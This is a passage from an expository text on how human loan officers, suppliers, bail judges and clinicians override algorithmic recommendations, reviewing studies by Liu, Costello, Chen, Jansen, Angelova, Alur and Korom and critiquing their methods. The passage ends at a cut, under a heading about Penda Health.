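Distance and hierarchy indicate how easily a lender could have used soft information, but not whether anyone used it. Keywords come closer to measuring actual use, although officers choose what to write down, as the Colorado child-protection teams did in their notes.

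### What hard data cannot explain

Liu used the unexplained part of decisions to study a large Chinese lender that made small, unsecured business loans between 2011 and 2015. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so officers who approved a loan mainly decided its size. Officers saw 70 recorded facts about each borrower and his accounts. They could also look at photographs of the business and phone the borrower, his family or his colleagues, which they told Liu they did in about half the cases.

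This lender is unusually useful to study because Liu had all the recorded facts that the officers had. Anything those facts leave unexplained therefore can't come from a number that only the officer saw. The lender also assigned borrowers to officers at random, so differences between officers don't come from differences between their borrowers.

Liu trained a separate machine-learning model for each of 28 officers to predict how much that officer would lend from the recorded facts:

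*soft information = amount lent − amount the officer's own model predicts*

Suppose the model predicts that an officer will lend a restaurant owner 50,000 yuan, but she lends him 60,000. The extra 10,000 might reflect a reassuring phone call, but it might also reflect her good mood or a pattern in the recorded facts that the model failed to learn.

The leftovers predict which loans do well, which they wouldn't if they were only noise. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of leftovers goes with a profit rate about 1.5% higher. Officers whose leftovers vary more also have fewer defaults, which would be surprising if the variation were mostly mood. This is good evidence that the leftovers contain some information, but it doesn't show how much of any one leftover is information. A larger loan can itself affect repayment, for example by paying for a better oven, so part of the link with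 profit may come from the money rather than from what the officer knew.

The method can also miss soft information. If an officer always phones borrowers whose cash flow has jumped, and usually lends them more afterwards, the model of her lending will predict larger loans from the jump. The method then counts part of what she learned on the phone as hard information.

The same officers used the recorded facts poorly. Liu calculates that giving the larger loans to the borrowers whom a model rated most likely to repay would have raised profit by at least 38%. The officers also lent too little to borrowers with one strikingly bad number in their accounts. But they gathered more soft information about those borrowers, perhaps because they had a strange number to ask about.

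This lender had no algorithm to advise its officers, so the study can't show how they would have responded to one. A researcher could adapt the method to a lender that uses one by adding the algorithm's recommendation to the facts in each officer's model. The leftover would then be the part of the decision that neither the file nor the recommendation explains.

### A slider for half the lenders

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether an institution that already uses an algorithm gains anything by letting people override it. They gave more freedom to half of the 428 lenders in a trial.

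The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. A paint manufacturer that gives a hardware shop 45 days to pay is lending to the shop, usually without interest, and its main decision is how much the shop may owe. These suppliers bought advice from Credit2B, which used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time. Credit2B scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit line, the most the supplier should let that customer owe.

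Many suppliers required staff to attach the Credit2B report to every approval. Some employees had to follow the recommended credit line exactly, and others could depart from it only slightly or with a senior manager's permission. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave the treatment group a slider that started at the recommended line and moved towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive". Moving the slider changed the line on the report, so employees could depart from the recommendation and still attach a report that matched their decision.

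Both groups saw the recommendation before and during the trial, so the trial measures the effect of making a recommendation easier to override for people who already receive it. It can't measure an access effect. The treatment group also received an email, a webinar and a website banner encouraging it to use its private information, so the estimate combines the effects of permission and encouragement. A third group that received the encouragement but no slider would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

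### What the lenders did with it

Credit2B didn't save the slider's positions, so Costello and colleagues compare what each customer owed with the recommended credit line. They assume that customers borrow as much as they are allowed to, since the credit is free.

Even before the trial, the average gap was about 51% of the recommended line in both groups, so the control group was never a machine-only baseline. After the launch, the gap grew by about 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the control group, or an extra $18,000 or so on a recommended line of $100,000. Comparing how different suppliers treated the same customer in the same month gives a smaller increase of 13 points.

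Lenders with the slider made a few large increases and many small cuts. Their total lending didn't clearly change, although the estimate is compatible with a rise or fall of around 30%. Before the trial, customers in the safest score band held more than half of these lenders' credit, and the lenders then moved some of it to customers with lower scores.

Over the next two months, loans in the slider group were less likely to become overdue. The table compares the change in the overdue share with the change in the control group:

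| Customers | Difference in percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 | Yes |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −17.8 | Yes |
| Private firms with social media accounts | −4.5 | No |
| Firms with many suppliers | +24.9 | Barely |

Costello and colleagues conclude that discretion helps when little public information is available about a customer. The model has little data on a private firm with no social media account, while the supplier's staff may talk to its owner every week. The researchers found no clear benefit from discretion for firms that have an account, and they suggest that models now use information that once required a personal relationship.

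Suppliers competing for the same customer may have accepted slower payment to win its business. Orders in the slider group roughly doubled relative to the control group. (The paper reports this as a 68% increase, but 0.68 is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to about 97%.) The uncertainty range runs from 4% more orders to nearly four times as many. The figures cover each supplier's total orders, so they can't show whether the new orders came from the customers who received more credit.

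The orders make it harder to tell whether decisions improved. Credit2B trained its model to predict late payment, but a paint supplier also cares about sales. A generous credit line for a slow payer looks like a mistake if on-time payment is the only standard, but it may still be profitable.

### Did the adjustments contain private information?

The payment result depends on an unusual calculation. Costello and colleagues weight each customer by how much the supplier was lending it in December 2018, keep those weights fixed, and check whether the overdue share fell in January and February. An invented supplier with two customers shows how this works:

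| | Overdue in December | Overdue in January and February |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 30% | 10% |
| Customer B | 10% | 30% |
| Supplier lends half to each | 20% | 20% |
| Supplier lends 70% to A and 30% to B | 24% | 16% |

A supplier who knew that A's trouble was temporary and B's was about to begin would lend more to A. Her overdue share would then fall by eight points, even though she hadn't changed how either customer behaved.

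But a customer who has just had an unusually bad month often has a better one next, regardless of what the supplier knows. By December, the slider group had moved credit towards customers with lower scores, so its customers probably had more room to improve. Some of the fall in overdue loans could have occurred even if the adjustments had contained no information. The same problem affects the rise of almost three points in customers' average Experian credit score. Researchers could address it by comparing customers who had the same score and payment record in December but whose suppliers had moved the slider in opposite directions.

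Other evidence suggests that staff did have information that wasn't in the model. They had written a comment about the customer in the previous year for 18% of the loans that departed from the recommendation by a large amount, compared with 6% of those that departed by a small amount. One comment reads "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Suppliers with the slider also adjusted the same customer's line by very different amounts, which is unlikely if they were all reacting to the same public news. Random adjustments would also vary, though, so this is weaker evidence than the comments.

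Costello and colleagues did not preregister their comparisons between kinds of customer. When they later used an algorithm to search for the customers whose credit lines changed most, it also picked out private firms with little social media and several suppliers. This makes it less likely that they chose those groups because the results looked good, but the search examined how lenders used the slider, not whether customers paid. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

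### Sorting an officer's comments

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures soft information mostly from the comments that officers at a Chinese online lender write to justify their decisions. The slider trial used comments only as a secondary check.

Loan officers at the lender, in Zhejiang province, made the decisions until 2020, then an AI made them alone until mid-2023. When a legal cap on interest rates prevented the AI from charging risky borrowers more, it rejected so many applicants that the company hired new officers to make the final decisions. The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then decides after meeting online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

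The officers were much more generous than the AI. These are averages for 18,490 loans that they approved in 2024:

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount available | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these applicants. That isn't an override rate, because the data exclude everyone the officers rejected. If officers approved 1,000 applicants, 610 of them against the AI's advice, and rejected another 2,000 whom the AI would also have rejected, they would have overridden the AI in 610 of 3,000 cases, or about 20%.

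Chen and colleagues classify each loan's comment using five yes-or-no criteria. They check whether it mentions the borrower's place in a supply chain, such as steady relations with customers; whether it mentions family support; whether it explains a past or current lawsuit; and whether it says that an existing client or an acquaintance referred the borrower. They also check whether the comment is longer than three quarters of the others, on the assumption that long comments contain more soft information.

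The family-support mark would apply to one borrower whose son was willing to help pay the interest. The lawsuit mark would apply to another who was the plaintiff in a pending lawsuit. A model whose data showed only that he was involved in a lawsuit might rate him as a bad risk.

These marks are more specific than a prediction residual, because they show what kind of information the officer had. But some of them describe facts that the company could record. For example, if being referred by someone predicts repayment, the company could add a yes-or-no question about it to the application form. Officers also write the comments to justify their decisions, so they have a reason to include what supports the loan and leave out their doubts.

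### Calculating what the officer added

For each loan, Chen and colleagues compare the officer's profit with the profit they think the AI's terms would have produced:

*added profit = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount borrowed*

In Chen and colleagues' worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The client borrowed 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan after discounting later payments. To estimate the profit on the AI's terms, Chen and colleagues assume that the client would have borrowed half as much, because his limit would have been half as high. They also assume he would have repaid it on the same dates, in half the amounts, at the AI's interest rate. That gives a profit of 3,491 yuan, so the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 yuan for every 100 borrowed.

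On average, the officers subtracted about half a yuan of value for every 100 borrowed. They added value on 52% of loans, but a small number of large losses pulled the average below zero. Loan size accounts for 89% of the variation Chen and colleagues can explain with the four ways officers departed from the AI. When an officer lends more than the AI advised, the measure is usually positive if the borrower repays and negative if not, so it mostly reflects whether officers lent more to borrowers who repaid.

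### What went with higher and lower added profit

The table shows how added profit differed between loans with and without each feature, per 100 yuan borrowed:

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in added profit |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Long comment | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| Comment mentions the supply chain | 2.4% | +0.51 |
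| Referral | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Borrower owes money to other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Rate no higher than the employee handling the application suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 |
| Officer is behind the usual number of approvals | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | 21.6% | −0.68 |
| Decision in the last hour of Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
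| Decision in the half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |
| Decision at the busiest times of day | 25.6% | −0.24 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that soft information lets officers add value, while personal ties, targets, complicated cases and tiredness reduce the value they add. The results for tiredness are the weakest, because when all the factors are included in one calculation, the effects of busy hours and the approach of dinner disappear and the Friday effect is no longer clear. These factors also explain little of the variation between loans, since added profit typically varies by almost seven yuan per 100.

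The result for low interest rates is partly built into the measure, because a lower rate earns less from any borrower who repays. The same-province result is more interesting, because any advantage officers had in understanding borrowers from their home province seems to have been smaller than the cost of favouring them.

On 1 July 2024, the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on how many of her past loans had defaulted. Afterwards, several kinds of comment were associated with larger gains than before, and the losses associated with a shared province shrank. Difficult cases were associated with larger losses. The new rule applied to all officers at the same time, so other changes that summer might explain some of these results.

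### What the missing loans could hide

Nobody assigned the comments at random, and the lender did not withhold soft information from any of its officers. A comment about a helpful son may be associated with profit because the officer learned about him, because borrowers with helpful sons differ in ways the study doesn't record, or because officers write more carefully about loans they have examined more carefully.

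In the slides, Liu raises two further objections. The more serious one concerns the assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. A larger loan may itself cause the default. Suppose an officer lends 100,000 yuan where the AI would have led to a loan of 50,000, and the company loses 40,000:

| If the loan had been half the size | Profit on the AI's terms | Officer's added profit |
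|---|---|---|
| Borrower defaults in the same way (the study's assumption) | −20,000 | −20,000 |
| Borrower manages to repay | +3,500 | −43,500 |

If the borrower could have managed the smaller loan, the study misses more than half the damage the officer did. Liu suggests estimating how the chance of late payment changes with the loan's size, rate and length. A simpler check is to compare actual late payments and leave out the hypothetical profit.

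The calculation is also odd for the 61% of loans that the AI recommended rejecting. A company that followed the AI would not have made these loans, but the study credits the AI with the profit on them. Chen and colleagues try replacing the AI's interest rate for these loans with the average rate from the previous month, as if the company had lent the money to somebody else. Their conclusions hardly change, but they still assume that the other borrower would have repaid or defaulted exactly as the real one did.

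Liu also objects that the study includes only approved loans. If officers approve a doubtful applicant with a supportive family only when the family seems rich, family support will be correlated with profit among approved loans, even if it predicts nothing among all applicants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't see rejected applicants, some of whom the AI would have accepted. Liu proposes counting the ones the AI would have accepted. If officers reject under 5% of the applicants the AI accepts, the concern is small, but at 20 or 30% the comparisons need much stronger warnings.

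The lender could test the value of soft information more directly by cancelling the online meeting for a random share of applicants. The officer would decide those cases from the AI's report alone, just as some radiologists in the X-ray experiment read images without the patient's history. This would put some money at risk, but a company that ran for more than two years without loan officers could presumably afford a few hundred such decisions.

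### Letting the algorithm decide

A lender can also randomise who makes the decision. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, analyse a trial at a US company that finances car purchases, mostly for people with poor credit. The company randomly sent each application to a human underwriter or to an algorithm that replaced the underwriter completely. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults, according to the published version's abstract.

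These are relative differences. Jansen and colleagues put the default rate on human-approved loans at about 23.5%, so 6.8% fewer defaults means a fall of about 1.6 percentage points. Some loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated the profit on those.

The three business and court trials that randomised part of the decision process changed different things:

| Trial | One group | Other group | What the difference measures |
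|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Judge without the printout | Judge with the printout | Access to the algorithm's output |
| Trade credit | Lender with a recommendation | Lender with a recommendation and a slider | More freedom to override |
| Car loans | Human underwriter | Algorithm | Replacing the person |

The car-loan trial compares decisions made by humans alone with decisions made by AI alone. It has no group in which underwriters decide with AI recommendations, so it can't show whether they would have followed a recommendation or whether their overrides would have improved on it.

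The company assigned applications at random, but the researchers see only the loans it made. The algorithm may have approved different applicants than the underwriter did, and different applicants may have accepted its offers, since several lenders usually bid for each loan. Both effects would result from using the algorithm, so a comparison of profits should include them. But they mean that the lower default rate doesn't show what would happen if the algorithm and the underwriter lent to the same borrowers.

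The underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The algorithm's advantage came from risky and complicated loans, where one might expect soft information to help underwriters most. In the slider trial, by contrast, discretion seemed to help most with customers for whom the model had the least information.

The people in the two trials had different information and incentives. A supplier's staff deal with the same customer repeatedly, while an underwriter may never speak to the car buyer and hears about the buyer, if at all, from a dealer who wants to make the sale. Underwriters also earned commission and had to outbid other lenders, which gave them a reason to charge too little. The algorithm's advantage was larger around limits in the lending rules where this conflict of interest was strongest, so pay, rather than poor judgement, probably explains some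 of the underwriters' worse results.

An underwriter can know something useful and still do worse than an algorithm. Suppose she loses $500 on a typical loan by misreading the recorded facts and gains $200 from something the dealer told her. The algorithm beats her by $300 despite that gain. Liu's officers similarly handled the recorded facts badly, but the unexplained part of their decisions still predicted profit. Testing whether a company can keep the $200 gain without the $500 loss would require another trial group, in which the underwriter sees the algorithm's recommendation and may override it.

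## Bail judges' overrides: testing whether they carry private information

Unlike the car-loan company, some US bail courts have for years shown judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them reject it, so their records contain thousands of overrides.

A court file doesn't show whether a judge overrode the algorithm because of useful information, bias or a passing mood. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and the defendant stays out of trouble, that proves little, because most released defendants do.

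Over many cases, informed overrides should lead to less misconduct than uninformed ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for this pattern in 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

### What the judges saw

The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 on new-arrest risk, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

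They didn't ignore the tool, since their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. (The displayed score changes from 5 to 6 at the same point, so this isn't a pure recommendation effect.)

The judges Angelova and colleagues study usually decide from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, so they have less soft information than Dane County judges. Most of what the study calls private information is in the report but not in the score, such as the detailed charge, the defendant's race and address, and warnings from the pretrial officer. Much of this is hard information that a different algorithm could use.

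### Comparing at the same release rate

A judge can override an algorithm without disagreeing with it about anyone's risk. Suppose the algorithm ranks 1,000 defendants by risk score and recommends releasing the lowest-scoring 840. Judge Cole accepts the ranking but is stricter, so she releases only the lowest-scoring 780. She has overridden the algorithm 60 times without using any private information. The defendants she releases will probably misbehave less often than the 840 the algorithm recommended, but only because she left out the riskiest 60.

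Angelova and colleagues remove the effect of strictness by moving the algorithm's cut-off until it releases the same share of defendants as the judge:

*cost of discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released at her release rate*

Misconduct means missing court or being rearrested. Judge Cole and the algorithm would release the same 780 people, so the difference in misconduct is zero. If she had released a different 780, the difference would show whether her ranking was better or worse than the algorithm's. The benchmark is therefore the algorithm's ranking at her level of strictness, not the recommendations she saw.

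### Estimating what detained people would have done

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and we can't observe what they would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem. In Dane County, randomly hiding the recommendation helped with it, but here every judge saw every recommendation. Angelova and colleagues instead use the near-random assignment of cases to judges. The court sits day and night and judges rotate through its shifts, so among people arrested at similar times, the choice of judge is unrelated to the defendant. The judges therefore receive comparable defendants, but they release different shares of them.

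The calculation for Judge Cole has four steps:

1. Find the score below which the algorithm would release 78% of all defendants, as she does.
2. Take everyone below that score, whichever judge heard the case. For each judge, work out what share of this group she released and how many of those people misbehaved.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released the whole group.
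4. Subtract that estimate from Judge Cole's own misconduct rate.

These invented figures show the third step:

| Judge | Share of the low-scoring group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn | 80% | 12% |
| Ellis | 90% | 13% |
| Ford | 95% | 13.5% |
| Line extended | 100% | 14% |

If 16% of the people Judge Cole released misbehaved, her discretion cost two percentage points.

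The result depends most on the assumption that the line continues to a 100% release rate. Judge Ford's figure needs little adjustment, because she released nearly everyone. But if lenient judges were also better at choosing whom to release, the line would be too low at 100%, where everyone is released and skill at choosing makes no difference.

In the real data, the line gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, below the 15.9% observed among the 83% whom judges released. This implies that the detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released, so judges would on average have detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the data are consistent with a rate for detained defendants anywhere from zero to about 20%.

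The main comparison is more reliable than this, because at lower scores there is usually a judge who released everyone. Angelova and colleagues also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, allowing for the best and worst possible behaviour beyond that point, and still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without using the near-random assignment, they could say only that this share was between 0% and 98%.

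### Nine judges in ten

In the main analysis, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. On average, their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The abstract of the 2025 journal article also reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

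The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the claim that most judges do no better than random is much less certain than the claim that most do worse than the algorithm. The 10% who did better amount to about six judges, and the data are too noisy to identify them reliably. But the differences between judges seem to persist. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted that she would do one point worse than the algorithm, she did 0.69 points worse on average in the second half.

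Angelova and colleagues also point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But by our calculation, the number of people who misbehave would rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more would be released.

All these judges saw the algorithm's output, so the study compares decisions made by judges with the algorithm's help to decisions made by the algorithm alone. It can't show whether the judges would have done even worse without the tool.

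### What the better judges did differently

To look for explanations, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest, whom they call high-skill. The high-skill group includes any judge with more than about a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm, so it is larger than the 10% of judges who probably beat it. The reported averages imply that this group handled roughly a fifth of the cases.

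The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. They also treated the facts in the score almost identically. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't help predict a judge's group. Former police officers were less likely to be high-skill, but with so many characteristics tested, one such result could be chance.

The groups differed more in how they used information outside the score. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more willing to release people with the warning signs listed on the report, which did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 judges answered, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less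 to race.

Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts that go into the score. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, and the low-skill judges did worse. This fits the idea that high-skill judges add information while low-skill judges add noise, but the result partly follows from how the groups were chosen. Both imitations performed only slightly worse than the algorithm, so judges selected for beating the algorithm were likely to beat their imitation too.

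Judges' reactions to shocking cases are more direct evidence of noise. Sometimes a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant, yet low-skill judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their rate down about 12 points at its lowest, two shifts after the case. High-skill judges showed no clear change. Across all judges, the extra detentions didn't noticeably reduce misconduct among the people released, and release rates soon recovered.

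The comparison assumes that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him, but the better judges may also have changed how defendants behaved. They set money bail less often, by about 10 percentage points, and more often ordered pretrial supervision (by 13 points) and drug or alcohol conditions (by 9 points). If treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous.

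This problem is larger in parole, where an override changes how closely an officer supervises someone. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studies people released on parole in Georgia, where an algorithm recommends one of three levels of supervision. It finds that overrides towards stricter supervision reduced rearrests, while overrides towards lighter supervision had no significant effect. The officers may have had private information about who needed closer supervision, but the result doesn't show this, because stricter supervision might have reduced rearrests just as much for parolees chosen at random.

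### Judges with other aims

A judge can look bad at predicting misconduct because she has goals other than preventing it. She might release a mother whose children have nobody else to look after them, knowing that the mother could well miss court. If the mother does miss court, the comparison counts the release as a mistake, even though the judge predicted the risk correctly.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the judges know this. They also test several other aims judges might have. The results are similar for each type of misconduct separately, so they don't just reflect judges caring more about violent crime than missed hearings. When offences are weighted by their estimated cost to society, 91% of judges do worse than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities,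 so the less accurate judges weren't simply giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

Finally, they repeat the comparison within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges do worse than the algorithm. The result is therefore unlikely to come from judges favouring one of these groups over another, but these comparisons wouldn't detect a judge who favours parents of young children. The study would still show that such a judge does worse than the algorithm at the task the law sets, though not that she misjudges risk.

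### Overrides before an election

A judge's willingness to override can also change while her information stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges facing competitive partisan elections with colleagues who were not up for re-election. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election.

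An approaching election makes a release that goes wrong more damaging to a judge, without making her reasons for releasing someone any less sound. This fits Albright's account of blame in Kentucky. An override rate measured in October of an election year may therefore reflect the election more than the tool.

Pooling the data over a longer period would hide the change. Angelova and colleagues report that, over nearly three years of hearings, the override rate was 23% both for the 17 judges up for re-election in 2017 and for the 38 others.

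Misconduct changed little before the election, which the paper interprets as a sign that public scrutiny doesn't make judges use the algorithm more effectively. But the extra detentions may have been too few to noticeably change the misconduct rate. The tool recommended detention in about a fifth of cases. If judges detained another 10% of those people, and 30% of the newly detained would otherwise have misbehaved, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

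### Swapping decisions between identical cases

Like the car-loan underwriters, a judge may have useful information and still do worse than the algorithm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test for the information itself. They ask whether a person's decisions help predict the outcome once the analyst knows everything the model knows. The hypothesis they try to reject is that they don't:

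*outcome independent of human decision, given the model's inputs*

The test pairs cases that have identical model inputs and swaps the person's decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the person had information beyond those inputs, swapping should make the decisions less accurate. Otherwise, it shouldn't matter which case in a pair got which decision, and accuracy should stay about the same.

Suppose a doctor decides whom to admit to hospital. Each pair below contains two patients with the same recorded symptoms and test results:

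| Admitted | Needed hospital | Effect of swapping the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, not Sam | Ruth | Two new errors |
| Tom, not Una | Una | Two errors disappear |
| Both Vic and Wyn | Vic | None |
| Xan, not Zoe | Neither | None |

Only pairs like the first two provide evidence, because both the decisions and the outcomes have to differ. Suppose 100 pairs include six of this kind, and the doctor admitted the right patient in five. With no extra information, she would have had an even chance of being right in each. There are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways to swap or not swap the six pairs. One of them gives six right choices, which beats the doctor, and six give five right choices, which equals her result. The test breaks ties by coin toss, so on average half of them count:

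*p = (1 + 6 ÷ 2) ÷ 64 = 0.0625*

A doctor with no extra information would do this well by chance about 6% of the time. A stricter test that counted every tie would give 7 ÷ 64, or about 11%. With more pairs, there are too many combinations to list, so the study used a computer to make random swaps 1,000 times.

### Doctors and gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments at three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The model was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score based on nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. They counted patients as needing hospital care if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

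The doctors were right in only 55% of cases by this standard. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60% of cases and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed hospital, compared with the doctors' 99%. A cut-off of 7 would have been right in 79% of cases, but would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed hospital.

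Yet the doctors could distinguish between patients whom the score could not:

| Identical pairs tested | Doctor admitted the right patient | Doctor admitted the wrong patient | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

The p-values are low, but the doctors' extra information improved accuracy by only about two percentage points. In the 1,000 pairs, swapping at random would on average add one error for each of the 42 right choices and remove one for each of the two wrong ones, which makes 40 more errors among 2,000 patients.

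The doctors' extra information may not have been soft either. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't in the score. A doctor can learn about them by asking the patient, but a hospital could also record the answer and give it to a model. The test shows that no algorithm using only those nine facts could capture everything in the doctors' decisions, but an algorithm with more facts might.

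The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. An admitted patient may have an urgent procedure, while a similar patient sent home may recover without one and never return. Only the first is then counted as having needed hospital, so the doctor seems to have known something even if she chose between them at random. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in general. They argue that missing outcomes are less of a problem here because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and because the hospitals can see who comes back. But the specialist can only treat patients who are in the hospital, so the decision to admit can still affect the outcome.

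### Valuable overrides and informed ones

The two methods can give different results for a judge who has useful information but misreads criminal records. Angelova and colleagues' method would show that her discretion increases misconduct, which might lead a court to restrict it. The swapping test could show that she has information that the algorithm lacks, which would be a reason to record that information and add it to the model.

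Failing the swapping test is weaker evidence than passing it. The doctor who got five of six choices right would have failed at the usual 5% threshold, although the larger samples suggest that the hospitals' doctors did have extra information. When the model has many inputs, identical pairs are rare, and pairing merely similar cases risks crediting the doctor for differences already in those inputs.

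Bail courts can't use the test directly, because in every pair of defendants that could provide evidence, the judge released one and detained the other, and nobody knows what the detained one would have done. Angelova and colleagues' method can handle those missing outcomes, but it needs many judges with comparable cases, including some who release nearly everyone. It also evaluates a judge's decisions as a whole, so it can't identify which of her overrides were mistakes.

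## Nairobi clinics: a language model that also runs unseen in the control group

A bail algorithm recommends one of two decisions, so anyone can check whether the judge's decision matched it. A match is much harder to define for a language model that can comment on a whole medical consultation in ordinary sentences. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied such a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The study partly addressed this problem by also running the model in the control group, without showing its output to the clinicians.

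### Green, yellow and red

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and one year of supervised practice. Each time the officer finishes a main field in the visit record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, a tool called AI Consult sends her notes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything.

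In one visit, an officer prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea and no sign of a parasite. After a red alert appeared with advice to stop the drug, the officer removed it from the prescription. When an officer makes a change like this, the model runs on the notes again and returns a new colour.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covers 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. The paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement both give a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579. The paper's list of exclusions also gives 39,579, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

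### Alerts that nobody saw

In the control group, the model read the notes at the same points and logged its colours, but the officers didn't see them. Korom and colleagues call this shadow mode. It let them compare the groups on the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the visit was red. This is roughly an override rate in the group that saw the alerts, and a disagreement rate in the control group, like the one in Dane County's odd-numbered cases.

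These are approximate shares of visits:

| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First response red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| First response red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 20% | 40% |

In the control group, fewer visits end in red than start in red, because officers fill gaps in their notes and change their minds even without seeing the alerts.

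By the end, a gap of about 20 percentage points had opened between the groups. Perhaps half or more of it was already present at the model's first response, before the officer had seen an alert about that part of the visit. An early alert about the patient's history could explain a better first prescription later in the same visit, but not the improvement in first responses about the history itself. That improvement suggests that officers had learned what would trigger an alert and avoided it.

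An ordinary override rate would miss this learning and might even make it look like growing resistance. Suppose an officer receives 45 red alerts in 100 visits and leaves 18 unresolved, or 40%. In a later 100 visits, she avoids the 20 easiest alerts and leaves 15 of the remaining 25 unresolved. Her override rate has risen to 60%, although the number of visits ending in red has fallen from 18 to 15.

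Running a model silently also creates an ethical problem. One control patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, died after the hidden model had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judge that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the officer had seen and followed them. A hospital could show clinicians the most urgent alerts in the control group, but it could then no longer compare care with and without the advice in the cases where the advice may matter most.

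### What Penda did in March

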